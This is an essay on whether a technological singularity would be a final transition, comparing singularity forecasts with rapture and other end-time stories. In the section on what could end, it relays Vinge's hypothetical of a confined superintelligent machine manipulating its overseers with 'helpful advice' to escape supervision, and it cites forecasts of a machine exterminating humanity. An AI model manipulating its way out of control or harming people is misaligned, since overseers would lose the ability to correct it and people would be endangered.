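# Would a Technological Singularity Be Final, or Could Further Transitions Follow?

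## What "singularity" means and the senses in which it could be final

A technological singularity is a proposed period in which technical progress becomes so fast or far-reaching that earlier ways of predicting human affairs stop working. In most versions of the idea, the main cause is machines more intelligent than people. Once such machines can design better machines, human thinking no longer limits the pace of progress. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well-behaved.

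Writers usually treat a singularity as an ending, but they disagree about whether it would end reliable forecasting, human rule or the human species. Any of these endings is compatible with further upheavals on the same scale, whether or not humans cause them. Early statements of the idea already differ on this point.

### What the first statements expected to stop

The earliest use appears in an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing, by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam was summarizing the conversation and did not record which speaker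 chose the word "singularity", though later writers credit it to von Neumann.

Because of the qualification "as we know them", a change from one kind of human affairs to another would satisfy the sentence, which mentions neither extinction nor intelligent machines. The sentence before it, where Ulam does quote von Neumann directly, supports the same mild reading. Von Neumann feared that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future", which assumes that human minds will still exist. A page later Ulam remarks that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, this means extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined, and singularities are places where such an extension can break down. Ulam does not draw the connection, but it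 fits an interpretation in which what fails at the singularity is extrapolation from the past.

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced intelligent machines to the discussion in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He reasoned that a sufficiently good machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought that whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

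Good opened his better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

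In this picture, invention continues faster than before, but humans no longer need to do it. Good also required that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Some quotations omit this condition, which can make the line sound like a prediction of humanity's end, but with it, people could make their last invention and still stay in charge indefinitely.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the term, doubted that the condition could hold. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium NASA co-sponsored, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge said he would be surprised if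 the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come about through computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge's essay announces the end of "the human era" but treats human extinction as only "one possibility", and perhaps not the most frightening. The best outcome he can imagine is that humans become their own successors. He claims that old models of the world will fail and that events will run beyond human control, but not that progress will end. He expects progress to end only if there is no singularity. In that case, hardware improvement levels off, nobody can automate the design work needed to go further, and the world settles into a golden age without further advance. He compares the singularity to the rise of human life on Earth and places the world that follows within a tradition of change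 and cooperation perhaps older than biological life, so he describes the singularity as one more step in a series.

### The meanings that later writers gave the word

By 2010 the term "singularity" had so many uses that some critics wanted to abandon it. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and named some of the people who hold each.

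| Meaning | Claim | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
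| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vernor Vinge |
| Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability together, until a crisis changes the dynamics | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
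| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it starts to slow | Theodore Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time | Few, if any |

Sandberg finds three main groupings in this list: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. One can hold without the others. Acceleration can continue for a long time without machines overtaking people, and Kurzweil, its best-known advocate, divides all of history into successive epochs. Machines could also overtake people without any acceleration. Sandberg illustrates this with a sketch from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low start. Observers barely notice the rise until it crosses the narrow range of human ability, when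 it seems to leap.

Some growth equations reach infinity on a definite date and give no values after it, but history would probably continue past that date, even though infinite progress sounds like the most final kind of singularity. Sandberg compares these equations with theories of gravity, whose singularities physicists take to mark the limits of the theory. He thinks a growth curve that runs to infinity probably means that growth will enter another regime or that factors missing from the model will take over near the date. He allows one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point, an infinite state of information at the last moment of a collapsing universe. Nothing could follow it because time itself would have ended, although Tipler's theory also implies that the universe's inhabitants would never experience reaching it.

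Two of the less common meanings have clearer implications for what comes afterwards. One is an inflexion point in the growth of knowledge. If the universe contains only a finite number of useful facts, knowledge must eventually level off, and the singularity is the brief passage from having almost no technology to having all of it. No comparable advance in knowledge could follow, though Sandberg notes that other forms of value might keep growing. The other meaning is a phase transition. Its proponents cite biological precedents such as the origin of many-celled organisms and of societies, where each new level of organisation became material for the next. There is no obvious reason to think a singularity of this kind would be the last such change.

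### Five things that could end

In the mildest sense of "final", people before the singularity cannot forecast what comes after it. Vinge describes science-fiction writers who could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead but now found an "opaque wall" across the near future. This limit depends on when the observer lives. A historian a thousand years later might find the same events intelligible, and the people living through them might forecast their own next decade well enough. The limit is also a matter of degree, since human experts predict the long term badly even in ordinary times.

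Human control could also end. Vinge compares a confined machine to a person locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of his own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. If machines escaped supervision this way and never returned to it, people would have made their last important collective decision, though they might still live long and comfortable lives.

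A third possibility is that no further transitions follow, where a transition is a change as large as the arrival of farming, industry or superhuman intelligence. For example, a civilisation might discover every useful technology physics permits and settle into one stable way of life. Fashions might come and go for a million years, but no further transition would occur. The singularity would be a final transition in the strict sense only in this case.

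In the remaining two senses, humanity disappears. In one, people engineer descendants with new bodies and minds, who carry on after the unmodified population gradually dies out. In the other, a machine kills everyone and then breaks down for lack of repairs, and no other intelligence ever takes its place.

These endings don't have to happen together. Suppose that machines take over government and research, treat people kindly, and rebuild their own civilisation every few decades. Human control has ended permanently, and no forecaster today could have described the result, but humanity survives and transitions continue. Now suppose that people stay firmly in charge but science has nothing left to discover. The future is fairly easy to predict, but the last transition has already happened. Even human extinction would leave open whether more transitions follow, because a successor could cause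 them.

### "Terminal" and "final" extinction

In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2023) distinguishes between humanity disappearing with a successor and disappearing without one. Terminal extinction would occur "if our species were to die out forever". Final extinction also requires that "we don't have any successors that take our place". In a third type, normative extinction, successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. These three belong to a list of at least six types, which Torres attributes to *Human Extinction* (2024), Torres's book on the history of the subject.

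Torres applies the terms to a machine with badly chosen goals that kills everyone and then makes paperclips forever. The extinction is terminal, because *Homo sapiens* has gone. It is not final under a very broad definition of a successor as anything that comes after us, since that includes the machine. Whether a mindless machine should count as a successor is a separate philosophical dispute. The outcome is still normative extinction for anyone who thinks a successor ought to care about more than paperclips. "Final" is also ambiguous about timing, because a successor may itself die out, and an extinction that was not final at first can later leave no successors at all.

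In Torres's scheme "terminal" is a weaker word than "final", though many readers would take it to be at least as conclusive, since a terminal illness ends in death and a terminal station is where the line stops. The chapter *Endgame Philosophy* recounts a different usage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 typology opposed "terminal" risks to "endurable" ones and required an existential risk to be both global and terminal. His definition covered the annihilation of intelligent life originating on Earth and any permanent and drastic reduction of its potential. Humanity's survival in a permanently stunted state would therefore be a terminal outcome for Bostrom, but not extinction in any of Torres's senses. If flourishing descendants replaced humanity, it would be terminally extinct in Torres's sense, but Bostrom's definition would not class this as an existential catastrophe.

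Torres introduced the distinction to criticize thinkers who, in Torres's view, care about avoiding final and normative extinction but are indifferent to terminal extinction. The distinction is useful even if one rejects that charge, because "humanity" can be defined in different ways. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a machine that had exterminated the human species. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count non-biological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, concludes without using the same labels that, under such definitions, *Homo sapiens* could disappear forever without "human extinction" having occurred.

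How much a successor matters also depends on why extinction would be bad. Torres separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. People who think all the harm lies in the process will judge a violent extinction by the suffering and shortened lives it causes, whatever comes afterwards. Those who also count the loss of future generations, or of art and science, have reason to ask whether anyone is left to continue them. Torres drew the distinction between terminal and final extinction but mostly sides with the first group, so it matters less morally to Torres than to many of the people Torres describes.

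### Which evidence bears on which ending

Fitted growth curves and economic history are mainly useful for judging whether further transitions would follow, because they show what happened when earlier accelerations ran their course. They help little with the other questions. Sandberg observes that using such data assumes a large process is already under way, and that the data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Models of self-improving machines are more directly relevant to human control, although Sandberg found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Models of self-improving machines and the physical limits on growth are also relevant to whether transitions would run out. Arguments about lock-in, the fixing of values or institutions for an extremely long time, concern both control and transitions.

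The most relevant evidence on forecasting is the record of past predictions, including the texts that announce an end. Studies of believers can explain why people find such announcements persuasive, but a belief's appeal is poor evidence of its truth. Whether a machine or an engineered descendant would count as a successor is largely a philosophical question, since people could have a complete description of its behaviour and still disagree about its moral status. If humanity left no successor of its own making, evolutionary statistics, fossils and the abilities of living animals would be the evidence on whether another intelligent species might arise on Earth and succeed it.

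## The singularity compared with the rapture and other end-time narratives

In some Protestant teaching, the rapture is the moment when Christ suddenly removes all true believers from the Earth. The preacher John Nelson Darby began to spread the doctrine in the 1830s, and bestselling books and novels have since made it known far beyond the churches that teach it. Critics of the singularity often compare it to the rapture, since both seem to promise that one sudden event, due within the lifetime of people now alive, will rescue the faithful from death and end ordinary history.

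The best-known texts behind both ideas also describe what happens afterwards, and in both a great deal does.

### Two timetables

One of the most widely read accounts of the rapture is *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), by the American evangelical writer Hal Lindsey with Carole C. Carlson. Lindsey reads the Bible as a forecast in which the founding of Israel in 1948 starts the countdown to the end. On a day that only God knows, believers rise to meet Christ in the air and receive new bodies that do not age. Everyone else faces seven years of tribulation. A ruler called the Antichrist first brings peace and prosperity, then declares himself God halfway through, and a nuclear war breaks out. Christ returns, destroys his enemies and rules on Earth for a thousand years, but some people still rebel. Christ judges them, then takes apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassembles them into a new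 heaven and a new earth, where the redeemed live forever.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The first four run from physics and chemistry through living things and brains to human technology. The singularity belongs to the fifth, in which human and machine intelligence merge. In the sixth, intelligence reorganises the matter and energy around it to compute as efficiently as possible, first in the region where it arose and then further out, until the whole universe is intelligent. Kurzweil adds that intelligence might then create or colonise other universes.

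| Order | Lindsey | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Build-up | Israel's founding and crises in the Middle East | Exponential improvement in computing and other technologies |
| The famous event | The rapture | The singularity, in the fifth epoch |
| Next | Seven years of tribulation | Intelligence saturates the matter in its own region |
| After that | Christ's return and thousand-year reign | Intelligence saturates the whole universe |
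| Later still | A last revolt and a judgement | Possibly, expansion into other universes |
| Final state | A new heaven and earth, for ever | None given |

The rows correspond only in order, since Kurzweil's scheme has no counterpart to the Antichrist and Lindsey's has none to the conversion of stars into computers. In both accounts, though, larger events follow the famous one. Lindsey's rapture leaves the planet, its governments and most of its people in place, whereas the final step in his sequence replaces the atoms. Kurzweil's singularity transforms one civilisation, and the stages after it transform everything else. He says explicitly that the singularity does not deliver infinite computing power. He estimates that even a fully saturated universe would perform about 10<sup>90</sup> calculations per second, and he turns to other universes as a way past that limit.

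Lindsey's series ends and Kurzweil's does not, probably because they place the greatest power at different points in the process. Lindsey's God exists from the start, has already chosen the destination and can guarantee that nothing disturbs it. Kurzweil's nearest equivalent to a god is the intelligent universe, which the process produces only at a late stage. Because that universe is still growing, there is no guarantee that any state it reaches will be final.

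His book shows that the most famous advocate of the singularity did not think of it as a final transition, but it is not evidence about what would actually follow one. His later stages are also much less certain than his earlier ones, because each stage depends on the one before it. The whole sequence is therefore less probable than any part of it, even though a detailed timetable often sounds more convincing than a vague one.

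### Transcension

Kurzweil also discusses the futurist John Smart's idea of leaving the universe, which looks more like the rapture than the singularity does. *The Transcension Hypothesis* (Smart, 2011) proposes that sufficiently advanced civilisations withdraw from space instead of spreading through it. Smart suspects that the universe develops somewhat like an embryo. Most genetic change is unpredictable, but a small set of genes, perhaps 2 to 5 per cent in complex organisms, changes very slowly and steers development through the same stages every time. Similarly, most of the universe's history would be open, but a few milestones would be fixed.

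One fixed milestone would be a move into ever smaller and denser spaces. Smart observes that the most complex things have taken up less and less space as the universe has aged: galaxies, then the habitable zones around certain stars, then the surface of a single planet, then cities, and perhaps soon computers. If the trend continued far enough, it would end in something like a black hole, and nobody outside could see what was happening inside. That would explain why astronomers have found no trace of other civilisations, even though some could have had a head start of one to three billion years.

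Transcension is not final either. Smart thinks civilisations that have transcended might meet and merge. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) imagined them comparing what each had learned and then perhaps making something more complex, possibly another universe, "in the next cycle".

In Smart's scenario, as in the rapture, a whole population disappears from view into a better existence, and those who refuse to go do badly. Smart calls civilisations that stay in ordinary space "developmental failures". The timing differs, though. The rapture is the first great event in Lindsey's sequence, while the departure of Smart's civilisations, if it counts as a rapture, comes after they have passed through a singularity.

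Smart concedes that proving his hypothesis with today's science "may be impossible", but he proposes two tests. Radio and television signals leaking from other planets should stop as each civilisation enters its own singularity, and planets with signs of life should be scarcer towards the centre of the galaxy, where older civilisations have had time to leave. Both tests are weaker than they look. Smart says the signals should stop "without exception", but he also allows for rare civilisations that resist, so he could explain away one that kept broadcasting. Silence would also give his hypothesis little support, since an otherwise empty galaxy would be just as quiet.

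The idea of making new universes resembles a proposal in cosmology that intelligent beings create black holes and so favour universes hospitable to life. This proposal extends the physicist Lee Smolin's theory that universes reproduce through black holes. Smolin (2014), in *Black holes in cosmological natural selection*, called one version of the proposal elegant but wanted to wait until physicists had thoroughly tested his own theory's few predictions.

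### Geraci's four features

An apocalyptic narrative is a story in which a corrupt present age ends and a radically different one replaces it. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has done the most detailed work on whether predictions about AI fit this description. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, the desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. His later work adds a fourth element, dualism, which produces the alienation. People who divide the world into good and evil, and who believe evil is winning, will feel out of place in it.

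*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) applies the pattern to Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. On the surface, Kurzweil's views have all four features. He separates the mind, which he values, from the body, which holds it back. He complains that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. He expects a new world in which minds live in cyberspace and matter becomes intelligent. He also expects people to copy their minds into machines, so that a virtual body will often do as well as a physical one.

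The match is looser than it first appears, especially on dualism. The ancient writers described a war between moral powers, but Kurzweil has no Satan, and a limitation such as a short memory is not a moral evil. Geraci notes a second difference in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an excerpt from a later book. He observes that most apocalyptic believers objected only to the bodies of sinful humanity, not to having bodies. They wanted a better body, whereas Kurzweil is fairly relaxed about whether he has a physical one at all.

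Vinge fits much less well, with at most one and a half of the four features. In his 1993 essay, he announces a new world but declines to describe most of it. He shows little of Kurzweil's frustration with human life, and he treats improved humans as one possible route to the singularity rather than as a reward for enduring the present. He rejects dualism almost outright because he suspects that the new era will be too different to fit the old frame of good and evil.

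Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast is a useful test of the catastrophic version. He argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The machine he predicts, like the paperclip maker in Torres's example, is indifferent to people rather than evil. No redeemed world follows, and nobody gets a better body. Alienation is also missing, at least from the warning itself, because Yudkowsky's complaint is that the present world will be lost, not that it is unbearable.

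Geraci calls apocalyptic believers "fundamentally optimistic" because they expect the end of this world to open the way to a better one. He argues that Hollywood disaster films usually described as apocalyptic are more correctly "eschatological", meaning that they deal with the end of times without the start of new ones. By this distinction, Kurzweil's forecast is apocalyptic, while Yudkowsky's default outcome is only eschatological.

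In *The AI Apocalypse*, the writer Ruby Thelot (2026) places the pessimists within the older pattern of end-time stories. She lists six stages that many of these stories share: a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to human survival, a rescue by some higher power, and a utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs during the tribulation, a misaligned machine threatens survival, and the researchers who align it with human values act as the saviour.

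This describes the public conversation about AI well enough as a whole, but hardly anyone in it holds all six beliefs in that order. The prophecy of escape from mortal bodies comes from the optimists and the threat to survival from the pessimists. Thelot writes that the cataclysm is "necessary for the arrival of paradise" in both the Christian and the AI story. That is true of Lindsey's story, but not of the view held by someone who wants the laboratories to stop and thinks that any paradise would depend on avoiding the cataclysm.

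### Hopeful and catastrophic versions

Christian debates about the thousand-year reign of Christ use more precise terms than "apocalyptic". Premillennialists such as Lindsey expect Christ to return before the thousand years begin, so the world will get worse until God intervenes. Postmillennialists expect him to return afterwards, so believers can help bring about the golden age by improving the world. According to the National Humanities Center, postmillennial optimism in the early nineteenth-century United States encouraged campaigns against slavery and drink and for better prisons and schools. Premillennialism survived alongside it, and the preacher William Miller calculated that Christ would return between March 1843 and March 1844. An interview in Christianity Today (1999) connects the balance between the two schools with the mood of the times, and suggests that premillennialism could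 thrive in a century of world wars and nuclear weapons.

Kurzweil is closer to the postmillennialists, because in his account steady progress leads into the new age without a collapse first. Yudkowsky shares the premillennialists' pessimism about where the world is heading, but he does not expect a rescuer.

The sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to overcome the limits of human biology), has applied types like these to forecasts about technology. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes (2008) noted that most research on how culture and personality shape people's sense of danger had covered fairly ordinary risks, such as handguns and nuclear power. He argued that threats to the whole species evoke deeper biases. Depending on the type, millennial thinking can make people underestimate or exaggerate a catastrophe, and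 it can make them fatalistic about preventing one. Hughes hoped that people who recognised these habits in themselves could separate well-grounded estimates of risk from the emotions attached to them.

At that time Hughes placed Yudkowsky among the hopeful. Yudkowsky's institute aimed to build a friendly superintelligence that would protect humanity from dangerous ones, and Hughes classed the project as messianic. Yudkowsky has since become the best-known pessimist in the field. He still holds much the same central premise, that machines able to improve themselves could quickly surpass people, but he now thinks it less likely that anyone will manage to control them. Someone can therefore move from the hopeful type to the catastrophic one while still forecasting an intelligence explosion, which suggests that the types describe attitudes to the forecast more than its content.

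### Stories in which the world starts again

Lindsey's sequence ends in a permanent state, but not all end-time stories do. In Norse mythology, many of the gods die in battle at Ragnarök, the sun darkens and the earth sinks into the sea. The poem *Völuspá*, the fullest early account, describes the earth rising green from the water a second time. Fields grow without sowing, the dead god Baldr comes back, and the surviving gods find their golden gaming pieces in the grass. In another poem, *Vafþrúðnismál*, a man and a woman called Líf and Lífþrasir survive the great winter by hiding in a wood, and their descendants repopulate the world. The Norse poems describe only one renewal, and they do not establish whether the new world will also end.

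In Hindu cosmology, the ages of the world repeat. Texts called the Puranas describe four ages, or yugas, whose lengths are in the ratio 4:3:2:1 and whose virtue declines from each to the next. The present Kali yuga is the shortest and worst, at 432,000 years. When it ends, righteousness returns and the best age begins again. One round of four lasts 4.32 million years, and a thousand rounds make a single day in the life of the god Brahma, after which the world dissolves for a night of equal length and then re-forms. No transition within this cycle is final, although a person can escape the cycle through liberation from rebirth.

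Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot from Calabria, also changed the Christian timetable, by adding a transition within history. The usual medieval view followed Augustine, who took the thousand years to be a symbol of the Church's present life. On that view, the coming of Christ was the last great turning point before the end of the world. Joachim divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and he thought the third was close. It would be a time of deeper spiritual understanding on Earth, before the Last Judgement.

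Technological forecasts vary in much the same way. Vinge expected that if there was no singularity, there would be a permanent golden age without further advance. Smart's merging civilisations and new universes are closer to the yugas, and he uses the word "cycle" himself. Kurzweil's epochs each build on the last, as Joachim's ages do, but Joachim believed that his third age would end in a judgement, and Kurzweil has no equivalent. Forecasts that give up the idea of a permanent paradise can still take several shapes. This variety is also a reason for caution, because the shapes cannot all describe the same future, yet people in very different cultures have found each of them persuasive.

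### Where the likeness breaks down

The most obvious difference is the cause. Lindsey attributes the changes to God and thinks technology mostly makes things worse, while Kurzweil attributes them to ordinary physical processes and human inventions. Both expect a power greater than humanity to complete the work, but Kurzweil's is manufactured, so people can inspect how it was made and could in principle prevent it by not building it.

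In some versions of the singularity, human choices matter only a little more than they do in the rapture. Lindsey leaves individuals one important decision, whether to accept Christ, and no influence over the course of events. Kurzweil's singularity requires engineers, but he also claims that the underlying trends have continued through wars and depressions without slowing, so an engineer who resigned in protest would change very little. Vinge also doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity if it was possible at all. Writers who warn of catastrophe leave the most room for choice, since a warning is pointless unless somebody can act on it.

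Lindsey's sequence also sorts people by faith. Believers leave before the tribulation, unbelievers suffer through it, and a judgement settles everyone's final fate. Kurzweil includes no such judgement. Moravec describes something like sorting, but by ability to keep up rather than by guilt. He thought that any entity that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, and that this could become a routine fate for people who stayed too long on Earth. Thelot expects selection by wealth, with a "Techno-Rapture" only for those who can afford the technology. If so, the selection would be unjust, but people could correct it by changing prices or laws, whereas they could not change divine election.

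The last difference is how easily the predictions can be refuted. Vinge gave a window that closes in 2030, and Kurzweil published curves that anyone can compare with later measurements. Lindsey also suggested a rough date, writing that the events might fall within about forty years of 1948, and that period has passed. But because his sequence rests on the authority of scripture, a missed date counts against his interpretation and not against the promise itself. A believer in the singularity can also keep the prediction by postponing the date. Claims about the near future, such as how quickly machines improve at designing machines, are the easiest to test. Nobody alive today will be able to check whether the universe becomes saturated with intelligence, so Kurzweil's sixth epoch is no more testable than Lindsey's new heaven.

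### "The rapture of the nerds"

The phrase "the Rapture for nerds" is usually traced to *The Cassini Division*, a 1998 novel by the Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, in which a character uses it to mock the singularity. The wording may have circulated earlier among enthusiasts online. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross made it better known in 2012 with their novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. MacLeod's book is set long after a singularity of sorts. Uploaded minds have remade Jupiter, unmodified humans are still around, and the two groups are heading for war, so the singularity in the novel was not final.

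As an argument, the joke depends on resemblances between the singularity and the rapture. In May 2011, on the eve of a rapture that the broadcaster Harold Camping had predicted, the religious journal First Things listed eight. Several are fair, since both events are supposed to bring the defeat of death, a new age, an end to suffering and better bodies. Another, that belief in each rests on faith, assumes what the list was meant to show, because the dispute is about whether any evidence supports the forecast of a singularity.

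Thelot concludes, more practically, that the similarities make warnings about AI "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as expressions of old anxieties. The similarities alone do not support this conclusion, because a claim can resemble a myth and still be true. When the Belgian priest Georges Lemaître proposed around 1930 that the universe had expanded from a tiny, dense beginning, some physicists thought it sounded suspiciously like the book of Genesis, and Fred Hoyle disliked it partly for that reason. The theory won acceptance because astronomers found radiation left over from the early universe. Similarly, nuclear weapons are dangerous even though Lindsey identified them with the fire and brimstone of prophecy.

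The origin of a belief matters more when the belief has little other support. Geraci argues that ideas about transcendent machines and uploaded minds grew out of Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. He contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto priests have performed rituals to welcome industrial robots into factories, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Robots can be sacred there without saving anyone from death. Two cultures are too few to prove what caused the difference, and Geraci deliberately leaves aside whether the predictions are accurate. But if he is even partly right, many people in the West would find the singularity attractive whether or not it was coming, so their enthusiasm would be very weak evidence for it. This does not weaken Good's argument about machines that design better machines, because readers can examine its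 steps without knowing anything about his religious background.

A stronger form of the charge rests on the record of failed predictions. The historian Richard Landes, in a round table for PBS's *Apocalypse!*, remarked that apocalyptic beliefs are remarkably resilient considering that they are "always wrong". Thelot points to a list of more than 200 dates that people have publicly set for the end of the world. So many failures are a good reason to start with a low estimate of the chance that the next predicted date is right. They are weaker evidence than they seem against forecasts of human extinction, because if one had been correct, nobody would be left to record it. Most of the predictions on the list also came from interpreting scripture, so their failure is little evidence against a forecast based on the performance of computers. Failed forecasts about technology would be a fairer comparison.

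Scholars of religion have mixed views of debunking. An essay in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) warns that trying to rescue dupes, however sincerely, usually obscures more than it reveals. Hughes's approach is more useful because it lets a reader discount some parts of a forecast and keep others. The parts to distrust are the claims that end-time stories tend to make whether or not the argument requires them: that the great change will come within the author's lifetime, that it will happen all at once, and that it will settle everything. If anything, the idea of a machine that designs a better machine implies a series of changes rather than a final one.

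## What studies of singularity believers have found

Kurzweil's books show what he expects, but not whether his readers agree. Researchers have studied what other people think by visiting laboratories, interviewing users of virtual worlds, collecting tweets and sending out questionnaires. They have mostly studied whether and when people expect a great change, and much less often what people expect afterwards.

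### Roboticists and residents of Second Life

Geraci, who found apocalyptic features in the writings of Kurzweil and Moravec, also looked for people who shared their hopes. He visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked. Many of the people he met there said they had never discussed these predictions before, though many of the older staff had read Moravec's *Mind Children* and quite a few graduate students had come across the same ideas in science fiction. Moravec had left for a company that designed warehouse robots. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci recalls an email in which Moravec said he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it.

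Geraci's visit gave him only impressions of one institute, but it suggests that people can build robots for years without thinking much about a singularity. He found more interest among hobbyists. In a survey that robots.net and other outlets promoted, 30 per cent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one book of the kind Kurzweil and Moravec write. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share may be lower, and those who had read such a book did not necessarily accept its claims.

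Some of Geraci's other evidence also measures attention more than belief. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers, published a special report on the singularity, but most of its contributors thought it was very distant or impossible. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found, but some of them may have just wanted to meet its backers from NASA and Google. Attention can still give an idea influence. A 2007 report by a US congressional committee discussed the singularity and cited Kurzweil, whether or not any committee members expected one.

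Geraci found committed believers in Second Life, an online world where people interact through virtual bodies. Oxford University Press, which published his book on the subject, lists the game's devotees among the people he interviewed. HuffPost quotes the book as calling transhumanism "a religious movement brought to Second Life" by people who saw the game as the perfect place to realise Moravec's vision of a universe of thinking machinery. By this account, they were believers before they joined. They had also chosen to spend much of their time in virtual bodies, so the idea of uploading their minds probably appealed to them more than it would to most people.

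### Religious language about algorithms

In *Blessed by the algorithm*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2020) studied a much more casual kind of religious talk. People use the title phrase on Twitter when software has worked in their favor. She collected 181 tweets containing it, dated between September 2014 and October 2019, and sorted them by hand into seven types. Some people felt blessed because their video had spread widely, others because a music service had matched their taste or a ride-hailing app had sent them good jobs. She counted 26 tweets that also contained a specifically religious element, such as a prayer or an altar.

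The most tweets came in March 2018, after a Twitter executive repeated a remark he had heard from a Lyft driver. Drivers and video makers depend for their income on systems whose workings they cannot see, and Singler suggests this makes it easier to imagine that the systems have intentions. Many of the tweets were jokes, but she argues that jokes matter because they make the idea of an AI god familiar and give new religious movements something to build on.

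Singler says that the sample is small and that only a much larger study, outside Twitter, could show whether such tweets influence how people talk in general. The tweets are also limited as evidence about belief in the singularity, because the algorithms they mention recommend songs and assign taxi rides, and somebody who thanks one may have no opinion about superintelligence.

Her second case, the Turing Church, is closer to the subject. It is a transhumanist movement that grew out of several online communities, and Singler had interviewed people from the groups she discusses. Giulio Prisco, one of its founders, expects humanity to go to the stars, find gods there, build gods, become gods and resurrect the dead. Building a superhuman machine is one step in this plan, and our descendants remake the universe afterward. The historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, whom Singler cites, reads such stories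 as plans for humanity's collective suicide. Prisco would not put it that way, but the two readings are compatible, because a humanity that turned itself into gods might be, in Torres's terms, terminally extinct but not finally extinct.

Other people with similar forecasts reject the religious comparison. Yudkowsky once wrote about a "Sysop", a machine that would run the world as a systems operator runs a computer network. Mitchell Howe, who wrote a guide to the idea, objected that a Sysop would not want worship and would take orders from mortals. Classing everyone who expects a superintelligence as a worshipper would therefore misdescribe some of them.

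### How believers handle dates

Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not yet ended. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in a dictionary of apocalyptic movements, gives only the 2030 limit. Vinge died in 2024 and does not appear to have revised either date.

According to CDAMM, Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2019 computers would match the processing power of the human brain, leaving no clear distinction between humans and computers. In 2019 people could still easily tell the two apart, but in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he kept 2045 as his date for the singularity and 2029 as the year when machines reach human-level intelligence.

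These forecasts are less specific than a prediction that the rapture will happen on a particular day. The most exact date in the literature, 13 November 2026, comes from an equation for population growth, not from a movement of believers. So nobody yet knows how people who expect a singularity would react if it clearly failed to arrive when predicted. Research on failed prophecy offers a comparison, but its most famous study is now in serious doubt.

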